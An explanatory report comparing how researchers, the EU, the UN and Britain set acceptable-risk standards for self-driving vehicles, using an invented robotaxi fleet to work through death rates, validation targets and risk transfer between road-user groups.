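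A regulator could respond by giving pedestrian deaths more weight, but the fleet would fail only if one pedestrian's death counted for more than seven occupants' deaths. Alternatively, the regulator could refuse any increase in risk to a group, whatever the benefit to others. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommended this second approach to the European Commission.

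The Ethics Commission's reasoning about vaccination supports the same conclusion. The Commission approved of minimising the number of victims only where everyone's risk falls, because everyone then has a reason to agree in advance. Someone who walks everywhere has no such reason to agree to this fleet. The Commission was discussing crash software and did not apply this condition to licensing, but the fleet would fail to meet it if a regulator did.

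The result of a ban on risk transfer depends on how the regulator divides people into groups. Koopman and Widen list road workers, children, cyclists, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. With enough groups, almost any new vehicle will increase the risk to at least one of them. Many people also belong to more than one group, so a resident who walks a little and rides a lot could be safer overall with the fleet even if it increases the risk to pedestrians.

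Small groups also have few crashes to count. The fleet would have to drive for about 150 years before a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 pedestrian deaths a year would typically be distinguishable from chance. A fleet a hundred times larger would need about a year and a half, but would cause 10 extra pedestrian deaths a year in the meantime. A regulator who wanted to prevent those deaths would have to rely on injuries, near misses and simulations.

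### Koopman and Widen's other criteria

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, think a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough. They also want a ban on shifting risk to vulnerable groups and four other conditions.

They would hold a "computer driver" to the same law of negligence as a person. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, its company should still be responsible even if the fleet has saved lives elsewhere. Courts do not excuse human drivers on those grounds. This is a strong argument about who is liable for a particular death, but a regulator deciding whether to license the fleet has to consider everyone the vehicles might kill or save.

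Koopman and Widen would require a company to do better than human drivers both on the crashes for which it is to blame and on all crashes. They describe a fleet that gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers because it brakes unexpectedly. The law might blame the driver behind every time, but the fleet would still be causing extra crashes.

They would also make companies follow the industry's own safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because deaths are too rare to show early on whether a prediction of safety was right. A faulty software update, like version B of the hypothetical driving software, could also cause many severe crashes at once, and a forecast that treats crashes as independent would miss this. Following a standard requires the developer to look for known types of failure, but it does not prove that a vehicle is safer than a human driver.

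Koopman and Widen add that regulators usually ask whether a specific behaviour is unreasonably dangerous, not whether the whole vehicle lowers the death rate. A vehicle with an excellent safety record can therefore still face a recall over how it handles stop signs. They would require companies to reduce the risk of each behaviour separately.

Their last condition covers ethics and fairness. They object to testing unproven vehicles in poor neighbourhoods, where injured people are likely to receive less compensation. They also object to blaming a test driver for failures that the company made likely, and cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle. The test driver received probation. Uber faced no criminal charge, although federal investigators had found serious failings in its safety culture.

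Much of this case depends on predictions about what the public will accept. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. This is evidence about social acceptance and does not show that a smaller improvement would be wrong. The arguments about negligence and fairness do not depend on these predictions.

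### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made the opposing case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Koopman and Widen say the report popularised the idea that self-driving vehicles should be deployed once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. On this view, any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner, because people die while a government waits for nearly perfect vehicles.

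In a hypothetical country that illustrates the argument, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and automated vehicles could take over all the driving at once. The vehicles are 10 percent safer than human drivers in year 1 and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer in year 9, where they stay. If the government allows them immediately, they save 100 lives in the first year, 200 in the second, and so on, for a total of 3,600 by the end of year 8. If it waits until they are 90 percent safer, it saves nobody in those eight years. From year 9 both policies save the same number of lives each year, so allowing the vehicles early is never worse.

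The example assumes that the vehicles improve at the same rate under both policies. If they learn mainly from driving on public roads, waiting leads to even more deaths, since each further year of delay adds another 900. If companies could learn almost as much from simulation and supervised tests, they might reach the 90 percent level sooner without public deployment, and the advantage of an early start would shrink.

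It also assumes the public stays calm. Suppose instead that a terrible crash at the end of year 1 leads the government to ban the vehicles until year 13. The early start then saves 100 lives before year 13, while the patient policy saves 3,600 between years 9 and 12. Koopman and Widen fear such a loss of trust but do not estimate how likely it is.

A 10 percent threshold is also very hard to verify. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. For a 10 percent improvement to stand out clearly from chance, a fleet would have to drive roughly 28 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 380 deaths. A government that deploys vehicles at this threshold is therefore acting on a prediction, and the vehicles might be somewhat worse than human drivers. The first road users would then bear extra risk for the benefit of later ones, which Koopman and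 Widen regard as another form of risk transfer.

They acknowledge that their own limits on risk transfer may also reduce the safety benefit of the technology, but do not estimate by how much. With the invented fleet, a regulator who refused to license the vehicles until they were no worse for pedestrians might have to wait two years. Over that time, the refusal would on average prevent 0.2 pedestrian deaths and lead to 1.4 more deaths among vehicle occupants.

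## The European Union and the United Nations: approval by safety case

European Union law also compares self-driving vehicles with human driving, but manufacturers must work out what the comparison requires and prove that their vehicles pass. The main rules are in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. They apply to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and to vehicles that park themselves.

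An approval authority in one member state examines the manufacturer's safety case, tests the vehicle and grants or refuses approval. Each country can still regulate how approved vehicles operate on its roads.

EU law has kept fleets small. At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission began to lift this limit in March 2026, starting with automated parking, so the limit still applies to robotaxis. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove for a little over seven hours a day, together they would drive 4 million hours in a year, as many as the invented fleet.

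### No more risk than manual driving

Under the regulation, risk to occupants and other road users is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" within the ODD. The March 2026 amendment did not change this definition. A robotaxi that poses the same risk as a human-driven taxi would pass this test, whereas Germany's Ethics Commission wanted a reduction in harm.

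The rules for assessing a vehicle require more than the single average suggested by the word "overall". The manufacturer must show that neither the total risk nor the risk in any safety-relevant scenario rises. If the regulation applied to BMW's simulated motorway system, it could fail the scenario test at the end of a traffic jam, despite its good overall result.

The scenario test also restricts risk transfer. One version of the invented fleet halves total deaths but kills 0.5 pedestrians a year where human drivers would kill 0.4. The fleet fails if the extra deaths happen at crosswalks and the manufacturer treats crosswalks as a separate scenario. With a broader scenario, such as "driving through a junction", fewer occupant deaths could offset the extra pedestrian deaths. The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, and manufacturers generate the rest.

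### One death in 10 million hours

Paragraph 7.1.1 of the regulation's Annex II requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for its own vehicle. The manufacturer must take into account crash data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art in technology, where such information is available. A footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The 2026 amendment did not change the paragraph or the footnote.

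The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published non-binding guidance on the regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) says the figure comes from aggregate EU crash data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but does not show the calculation.

Ciuffo and colleagues also list reasons not to rely on this figure. It describes the whole transport system, while a robotaxi should be compared with taxis and a self-driving truck with trucks. Crash totals also don't measure how many deaths competent and careful drivers would cause. A manufacturer could allow for these gaps by choosing a stricter threshold, and Ciuffo and colleagues think it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time. They accept expert judgement where no suitable data exist.

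The Commission's figure of one death in 10 million hours is stricter than it looks, because at an average of 25 mph it equals one death in 250 million miles. The American rate that Koopman and Widen cite is more than three times as high, at about one death in 74 million miles. European roads are safer than American ones, which explains part of the difference, but nobody outside the Commission can tell how much without seeing its calculation.

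### The invented fleet by the hour

The hypothetical fleet drives for 4 million hours a year, so the footnote's threshold would allow it 4,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.4 deaths a year. It causes 0.6, or 0.5 with the sensor upgrade, so it exceeds the threshold either way. Human drivers would cause 1.2 deaths over the same distance, three times the number allowed.

Yet the fleet's risk is not unreasonable under the regulation's definition, because the fleet kills half as many people as human drivers would. Its manufacturer would presumably propose a criterion based on local taxi crashes instead of using the footnote.

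The number of deaths the hourly threshold allows per mile also depends on average speed. A slower fleet takes more hours to cover the same 100 million miles, so the threshold allows more deaths over that distance.

| Average speed | Hours per year | Deaths allowed | Fleet (0.6 deaths) | With upgrade (0.5 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 10 million | 1.0 | Passes | Passes |
| 18 mph | 5.6 million | 0.56 | Fails | Passes |
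| 25 mph | 4 million | 0.4 | Fails | Fails |
| 50 mph | 2 million | 0.2 | Fails | Fails |

The table holds deaths per mile constant, but slower crashes are less deadly, so a slower fleet would probably cause fewer deaths as well. But an operator could also pass without making anyone's journey safer, if its cars spent more time stuck in traffic or if it counted the time they wait at the kerb with the system switched on. Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead.

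### From a criterion to a test target

A manufacturer cannot wait for deaths before it applies for approval, so it needs a validation target. The simplest one is a long enough period of driving without a death. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate, then

chance of no deaths in *T* hours = e^(−rate × *T*)

At a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the chance of having no deaths falls to 5 percent after about 30 million hours. A developer that wanted 95 percent confidence that its vehicles met this threshold would have to run the hypothetical fleet for seven and a half years without a death. Even if the vehicles were twice as safe as the threshold, the fleet would have only a 22 percent chance of completing that period without a death.

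ISO 21448 offers a way around this, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse for automatic emergency braking. Engineers choose a hazardous behaviour that is far more common than deaths, such as braking for no reason, and work out how often it can happen before it uses up its share of the permitted harm:

allowed rate of false braking = permitted death rate ÷ (chance that a vehicle is close behind × chance that it fails to stop × chance that the crash kills someone)

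Suppose a developer allots a tenth of the total, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to false braking. A vehicle is close behind in 1 of 100 cases, it fails to stop in 1 of 10 of those, and 1 in 1,000 of the resulting crashes is fatal. All these figures are invented. Each false braking then causes a millionth of a death on average, so the system may brake falsely at most once every 100 hours on average. About 300 hours of driving without a false braking would show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this limit.

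The test is 100,000 times shorter because the developer has replaced most of the driving with three estimated probabilities. If following drivers fail to stop in half the cases instead of a tenth, the system may brake falsely only once every 500 hours, and the test target rises to 1,500 hours. An approval authority therefore has to check the estimates as carefully as the test drive. It also has to ask why the developer allotted a tenth of the permitted deaths to false braking, since deaths from all other hazards must fit within the remaining nine tenths.

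### Three routes to an estimate

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to show that the residual risk is acceptable, and manufacturers may combine them or use others. One is to simulate a large sample of traffic scenarios, model the sensors' known weaknesses, and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs on real roads. Simulation is fast, but the list of scenarios and the sensor model limit how accurate the estimate can be.

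A developer can also replay complete recordings of earlier test drives with the current software in control. The replays provide estimates of collision rates and severity, which the developer can compare with those of human drivers. They also reveal situations that the software barely handled, and engineers can add variations of these to the simulated scenarios. Because the recordings come from real traffic, the developer does not have to guess how common each situation is.

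The remaining route uses real-world testing to measure the more frequent failures that combine to cause a rare one. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person. If each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the other, both miss 1 in a million. Showing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million encounters without a failure, but showing that a single sensor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

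The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If thick fog blinds both sensors in 1 encounter in 100,000, the combined failure rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated figure. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method only where the system's design supports a degree of independence.

### Combining risks without simply adding them

Their guidance contains two instructions that are hard to reconcile. Its account of the regulation combines the residual risks of all the scenarios into a "global residual risk", which the manufacturer compares with the threshold. But the section on probabilistic methods warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the relevant cases generally occur in unusual, rare conditions.

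Adding expected deaths across scenarios gives the correct total if the scenarios cover everything, do not overlap and carry the right weights. Rare scenarios make all three conditions difficult to meet. A cyclist in heavy rain might appear under both "cyclists" and "rain", and a scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

A vehicle can also pass or fail on the same test results, depending on how engineers estimate the death rate in each scenario. Suppose they test 50 rare scenarios and see no fatal crashes. The observed death rates add up to zero, which is a pass. If they instead use the highest rate that each test cannot rule out, say 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the footnote's threshold of 10⁻⁷.

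A sensible reading is that manufacturers should estimate the total from traffic as a whole, weight each scenario by its frequency, and report the uncertainty. Ciuffo and colleagues also recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. Favarò and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a single total.

### Where the Commission did set numbers

The regulation leaves the overall level of risk to manufacturers but sets precise limits for some situations. When another road user cuts in front of the vehicle, for example, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than

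*v* / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here *v* is the closing speed, β is how hard the vehicle can brake, ρ is the delay before it starts braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the car must avoid the crash if it has more than 1.64 seconds before impact. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

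For a shuttle with standing passengers, who might fall if it brakes hard, the formula assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, which raises the limit to 3.63 seconds. For pedestrians and cyclists, it assumes 6 m/s² even if passengers are standing. The Commission thus expects a shuttle to risk passengers falling in order to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, but not to avoid hitting another vehicle.

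Other provisions prohibit the software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm to someone is unavoidable. German law has the same rule. The software also may not treat people outside the vehicle as less important than those inside.

### Should manufacturers set their own level?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objected to paragraph 7.1.1 when the regulation was still a draft. It argued that regulators should set acceptable levels of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet them. ETSC also wanted the standard to require vehicles to be safer than current traffic, to count serious injuries as well as deaths, and to rise over time. The final text uses wording that ETSC suggested for pedestrians who step into the road, but manufacturers still define the criteria.

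The argument for the Commission's approach is that a single number would suit some uses badly. ETSC itself warned that old national data covering all kinds of vehicles would be a poor guide for automated parking, where speeds are low. However, a regulator could set a separate level for each use. The Commission moved slightly in that direction in 2026, when it told approval authorities to set the pass and fail criteria for automated parking tests. It also required those systems to avoid colliding with anything that crosses or blocks their path, at a top speed of 30 km/h.

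Approval authorities can also reject a manufacturer's criterion. They inspect the manufacturer's hazard analysis and validation plans, make spot checks, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. Once they are satisfied, the residual risk is considered acceptable under the regulation and the vehicle can enter service, though the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. But an authority that starts from a company's proposal has to find a reason to refuse it. The most sensitive analysis also stays on the company's premises, where officials may inspect it, so outsiders might never learn what level of risk the authority accepted.

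ETSC also wanted independent researchers to be able to collect the same raw vehicle data as manufacturers. It cited the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a reason not to depend on a company's own figures. It added in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving.

### Two UN regulations

The rules that governments adopted at the UN in June 2026 also depend on a safety case. They come in two sets because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, and takes effect only when a country adopts it into its own law.

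Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation took about ten years to finish and avoids a single "bright-line performance metric". In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the negotiations similarly says that both texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, monitoring after deployment and the manufacturer's safety management system.

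A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, approve software releases and learn from incidents. UN News reports that the system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system (ADS) and that auditors must examine it. An audit can reveal, for example, that a company ignores its engineers' warnings, but a company with excellent procedures may still misjudge a risk. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible.

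Newer "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, could make the safety case harder to write. In October 2026 Japan raised the concern that engineers cannot easily see why such a model acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour or find the cause of a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company could still present test results, but it would have trouble explaining why they should hold in situations it had not tested. A new UN working group has until January 2029 to propose changes to the regulations.

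Mutual recognition strengthens ETSC's objection. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence applied to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain said they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the authority most likely to accept its criterion, and other countries would then rely on that authority's judgement.

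### A competent and careful driver

Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, explains that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and create no unreasonable risk. Britain also uses a competent and careful driver as its standard. This standard is harder to meet than the EU's, which compares an ADS with manual driving in general.

Comparing the invented fleet with competent and careful drivers, rather than with human drivers in general, could change the result. Suppose that competent and careful drivers would cause 0.55 deaths a year over the fleet's 100 million miles, and human drivers in general would cause 1.2. The fleet would fail with 0.6 deaths a year but pass with the upgrade, which reduces them to 0.5.

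But nobody can look up the figure of 0.55, because crash records do not show how careful each driver was. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept and allow for national differences. The manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, such as a computer model of an attentive person with a fixed reaction time. It could also check that the vehicle behaves as a careful driver would, for instance by slowing down beside a row of parked cars.

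The draft does not rank one approach above the other, although they can give different results. A robotaxi with very fast reactions might avoid more simulated crashes than the reference driver but still pass schoolchildren at a speed most parents would call careless. A cautious vehicle could behave well in every situation on the list and then crash in one that the list omitted.

### When a problem becomes an unreasonable risk

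Both the EU and the UN require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must report a crash without delay if someone needs medical treatment, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a set threshold. It has a month to report problems that may need a remedy, and it must submit a general report every year. The vehicle must record events such as emergency braking and system failures, with their time and place.

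Such a log shows when the vehicle braked but not what was in front of it. A May 2026 proposal for the UN technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

Manufacturers must report crashes and also performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. Negotiators disagreed about when a problem meets that threshold. SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed that a problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. The warning signs listed in the guidance would be examples to consider, not proof of such a risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

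A competing text for the July session would also count problems that go beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation", but it would remove a reduction in safety margins from the list of warning signs, as GlobalAutoRegs notes.

Suppose a software update makes robotaxis stop a little further into crosswalks than before, and nobody has been hurt. Under SAE's wording, the company would first estimate how often this might injure someone, and it would have nothing to report if it expected injuries to be very rare. Under the competing text, the company might have to report the change itself if the change fell outside the range it had predicted. SAE's version would spare authorities many trivial reports, but it relies on the company's own estimate, made when there are few or no injuries to base it on.

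Near misses might give earlier evidence. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on American driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identifies the crash about 88 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. However, normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms based on this measure would be false. The result also comes from human drivers, and a robotaxi that reacts faster might follow more closely without being more dangerous.

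The guidance meant to settle the wording is still a draft. Governments could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

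## Britain: as safe as a careful and competent driver

Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles, like the UN regulation's, is a careful and competent human driver. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

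A fleet can make the roads safer without being as safe as careful and competent drivers. The invented fleet, with 0.6 deaths a year, would make the roads safer by replacing ordinary drivers, who would cause 1.2, but careful and competent drivers would cause slightly fewer, at 0.55. A fleet that matched careful and competent drivers could still make the roads more dangerous if it added enough traffic.

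### The self-driving test

The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the Act's self-driving test. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, with nobody controlling it or watching the road to step in. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. Neither definition gives a level of risk. The transport secretary decides what is acceptable, and must have particular regard to the Statement when judging safety.

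Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first Statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until they do. Changing it later is easier, because a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it.

The Act is stricter about vehicles already on the road. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The minister can also choose a milder response, such as fining the responsible company or ordering it to fix the problem. Every year, the minister must publish a report on how authorised vehicles have performed and how far their performance is consistent with the Statement.

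### Three standards and no agreement

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation paper lists three standards that the English and Scottish Law Commissions considered during their review. A self-driving vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

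Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The three standards differ considerably. Crash statistics can show whether a fleet is safer than the average driver. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard and harder to check. It comes from the law on careless and dangerous driving.

The no-fault standard is stricter in one way, because even careful drivers have momentary lapses, as the safety charity RoSPA points out in *Automated vehicles* (2025). But it is weaker in another, because Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet that keeps getting hit from behind might never be legally at fault.

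In January 2022 the Law Commissions recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. That August the UK government proposed that the vehicles be as safe as a competent and careful driver, arguing that this is what the law already expects of human drivers. In the consultation that followed, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

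### The ten principles

The Department for Transport published its draft Statement on 17 June 2026. The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft requires only that vehicles be as safe as careful and competent drivers. It then lists ten principles, which the table summarises.

| | Principle | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, diversions |
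| 2 | Keep control of the vehicle | Smooth, stable driving, even in unexpected events |
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Acting in time to avoid or reduce harm |
| 4 | Adapt to the road and weather | Keeping safe margins |
| 5 | Behave predictably | Signalling clearly to others |
| 6 | Improve road safety for all | Minimising risk, with no "disproportionate increase" for any group |
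| 7 | Interact safely with all road users | Extra consideration for people most at risk |
| 8 | Interact safely with emergency services | Responding to officials' instructions |
| 9 | Operate only within design limits | Recognising those limits and having a plan for reaching them |
| 10 | Suit the territory | Fair comparisons with British drivers |

Most of these principles describe behaviour an examiner could observe in a car. Principle 6 is an exception, since a test drive cannot show whether a car improves road safety in Great Britain. It also calls for vehicles to minimise risk, without the Australian limit of what is reasonably practicable. Read literally, that would mean reducing risk indefinitely, but the principles are considerations for the minister to weigh, and falling short of one is not an offence under the draft.

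Principle 10 comes closest to defining the human benchmark. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

### Is the standard too low?

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence held in 2025, before the department wrote the draft. Some respondents thought that matching careful and competent drivers was unambitious for machines that never get tired. RoSPA wanted careful human driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Other respondents, including several from industry, warned that a higher standard would be hard to measure and would delay the vehicles.

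The UK government put the draft out for consultation until 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). CIHT (2026), a professional body for people who plan and run highways, responded by calling for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries, and explicit priority for the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government would submit a final Statement for approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

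The Department for Transport gives three reasons for not setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving. Nobody has defined a higher standard, a British one would require work from companies that the UN regulation does not, and that work would delay the safety benefits. The first reason is weak because the department concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either, and a higher standard such as "half as many serious injuries as careful drivers cause" is at least as clear. The argument about delay is better, for the reasons Kalra and Groves gave, but it depends on the length of the delay, which the department does not estimate.

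### Why there is no number

One respondent to the call for evidence suggested a numerical standard, such as requiring vehicles to crash a certain percentage less often than human drivers, or to perform like the safest few percent of drivers.

The department decided against this. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash data in the short to medium term. Crash rates differ between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local records unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late, since the minister has to decide before the vehicles have driven far.

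It chose to judge behaviour instead, partly because most people describe careful driving that way and partly because examiners can test it. Two government agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering something similar for cars that keep themselves in lane. There, a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

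These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number, but they are less convincing for the yearly report, because by then the vehicles will have a safety record. Suppose a fleet causes 5 serious injuries per 100 million miles where human drivers would cause 10. The difference would typically be distinguishable from chance after about 120 million miles, which the fleet would cover in 14 months. If the fleet caused 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles where human drivers would cause 1.2, it would take about a billion miles, or ten years, to distinguish that difference from chance.

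British fleets will be much smaller than that at first, so early reports may show little. But the department has said its monitoring will assess whether the vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims. To assess the first, it will have to estimate how often careful and competent drivers crash, whether or not the Statement gives that figure.

### Leaving out explainability

The draft has no principle on explainability, the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did. The department believes other parts of the regulatory system can deal with this better, and takes the same view of cyber security. Of the 61 respondents who gave an opinion on the proposed exclusions in 2025, 61 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Some objectors argued that the public would not trust vehicles whose behaviour nobody could explain, and that it would be harder to check whether such vehicles treated people fairly.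 RoSPA was particularly worried about end-to-end AI systems.

Testing a car's behaviour arguably makes it more important to explain that behaviour. Suppose a car slows down outside a school during its test. It will probably slow down for children elsewhere if the software detected the children, but it may not if the software only detected a lower speed limit. The examiner sees the same careful driving in both cases, and would need to know why the car slowed down to predict what it will do on another street.

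### From careful vehicles to safer roads

The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and that this will make the roads safer, but neither conclusion necessarily follows.

The first step relies on a sample of driving. A short test works reasonably well for people because examiners know what human drivers are like, and someone who handles one roundabout properly can usually handle the next. But software can perform perfectly on every test and then make a mistake no person would, and thousands of cars could make the same one. Some respondents pointed out that automated vehicles vary less than people do, so they might be consistently wrong in the same situation.

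The department supports its reasoning with American crash figures for Waymo's robotaxis. It acknowledges that they come from one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain. The figures also measure outcomes, so they cannot show that a vehicle that passes a test of behaviour will have few crashes.

The second step depends on whom the vehicles replace. Suppose careful drivers account for 70 percent of all miles and cause 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles. If the overall rate is 1.2, the other drivers must cause about 2.7. Replacing one of those other drivers with a self-driving car that is exactly as safe as a careful driver would save about 2.2 lives per 100 million miles, while replacing a careful driver would save none. Robotaxis that mostly replace sober professional drivers would therefore save far fewer lives than robotaxis that carry people who would otherwise drive home drunk.

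Some automated journeys may not replace driving. CIHT warns that automated vehicles could increase traffic and draw passengers away from public transport, walking and cycling. With its sensor upgrade, the invented fleet causes 0.5 deaths a year and is safer than the careful drivers. But if only 30 million of its 100 million miles replace ordinary driving, and the rest are new journeys or ones people used to make by train, the fleet prevents 0.36 deaths a year and causes 0.5, so it achieves the Act's first aim but not the second. About 42 million of its miles would have to replace ordinary driving for it to break even.

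Other road users may also react. Several participants in the government's research thought that overcautious cars would frustrate the drivers behind them, who might then take risks. The department's conclusion remains plausible, especially if the vehicles turn out to be much safer than careful drivers. But anyone reporting on the second aim would have to estimate how people would have travelled without the vehicles, which is hard to do from crash records alone.

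### A "disproportionate" increase in risk

In the call for evidence, 85 percent of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The draft addresses this mainly through principle 6, which says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" suggests that some increases are allowed, although the consultation paper explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which sounds like a ban on all increases.

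This matters a great deal for the version of the invented fleet that changes who dies. That version reduces deaths among vehicle occupants from 0.8 to 0.1 a year but raises pedestrian deaths from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Possible meaning | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|
| No group's risk may rise | Fails |
| No group's risk may rise by more than 10 percent | Fails, because pedestrian deaths rise by 25 percent |
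| Any rise must be small compared with the benefit to others | Probably passes, with seven fewer occupant deaths for each extra pedestrian death |
| No group may suffer a larger share of all deaths than before | Fails, because the pedestrian share rises from 33 to 83 percent |

The last reading would be a poor rule. A fleet that cut pedestrian deaths to 0.3 and occupant deaths to 0.1 would fail it because pedestrians would make up 75 percent of deaths, even though both groups would be safer.

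The draft also does not specify which drivers to compare the fleet with. If careful drivers would kill 0.2 pedestrians a year and drivers in general 0.4, a fleet that kills 0.3 raises the risk to pedestrians compared with careful drivers but lowers it compared with drivers in general.

To apply the principle after authorisation, the government would need crash data for each group of road users, which several respondents requested. Some also wanted records of victims' protected characteristics, such as disability and race. RoSPA is concerned that fear of automated vehicles might stop people from walking or cycling. Pedestrian deaths could then fall without walking becoming any safer, so the government would also have to measure how far people walk.

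Before authorisation, a company could test whether its sensors detect some people less reliably than others. Respondents were worried about children, wheelchair users and people with darker skin, though none of the 80 responses came from a disability group. If a system misses 1 in 1,000 people from one group and 2 in 1,000 from another, the company would need about 24,000 encounters with each group to have a good chance of finding the difference. Recordings and simulation could supply that many if they included enough people from each group.

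### What people said in the workshops

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops that the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility helped to run. Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk each had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers, and the Norfolk participants lived in Acle and nearby villages. The 84 participants heard from an expert, discussed crash statistics, sorted scenarios and evidence, and answered surveys before and after.

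Most of the drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. Participants also differed on how high the standard is. One participant in Stirling said half of drivers meet it, while others compared it to the top 5 percent.

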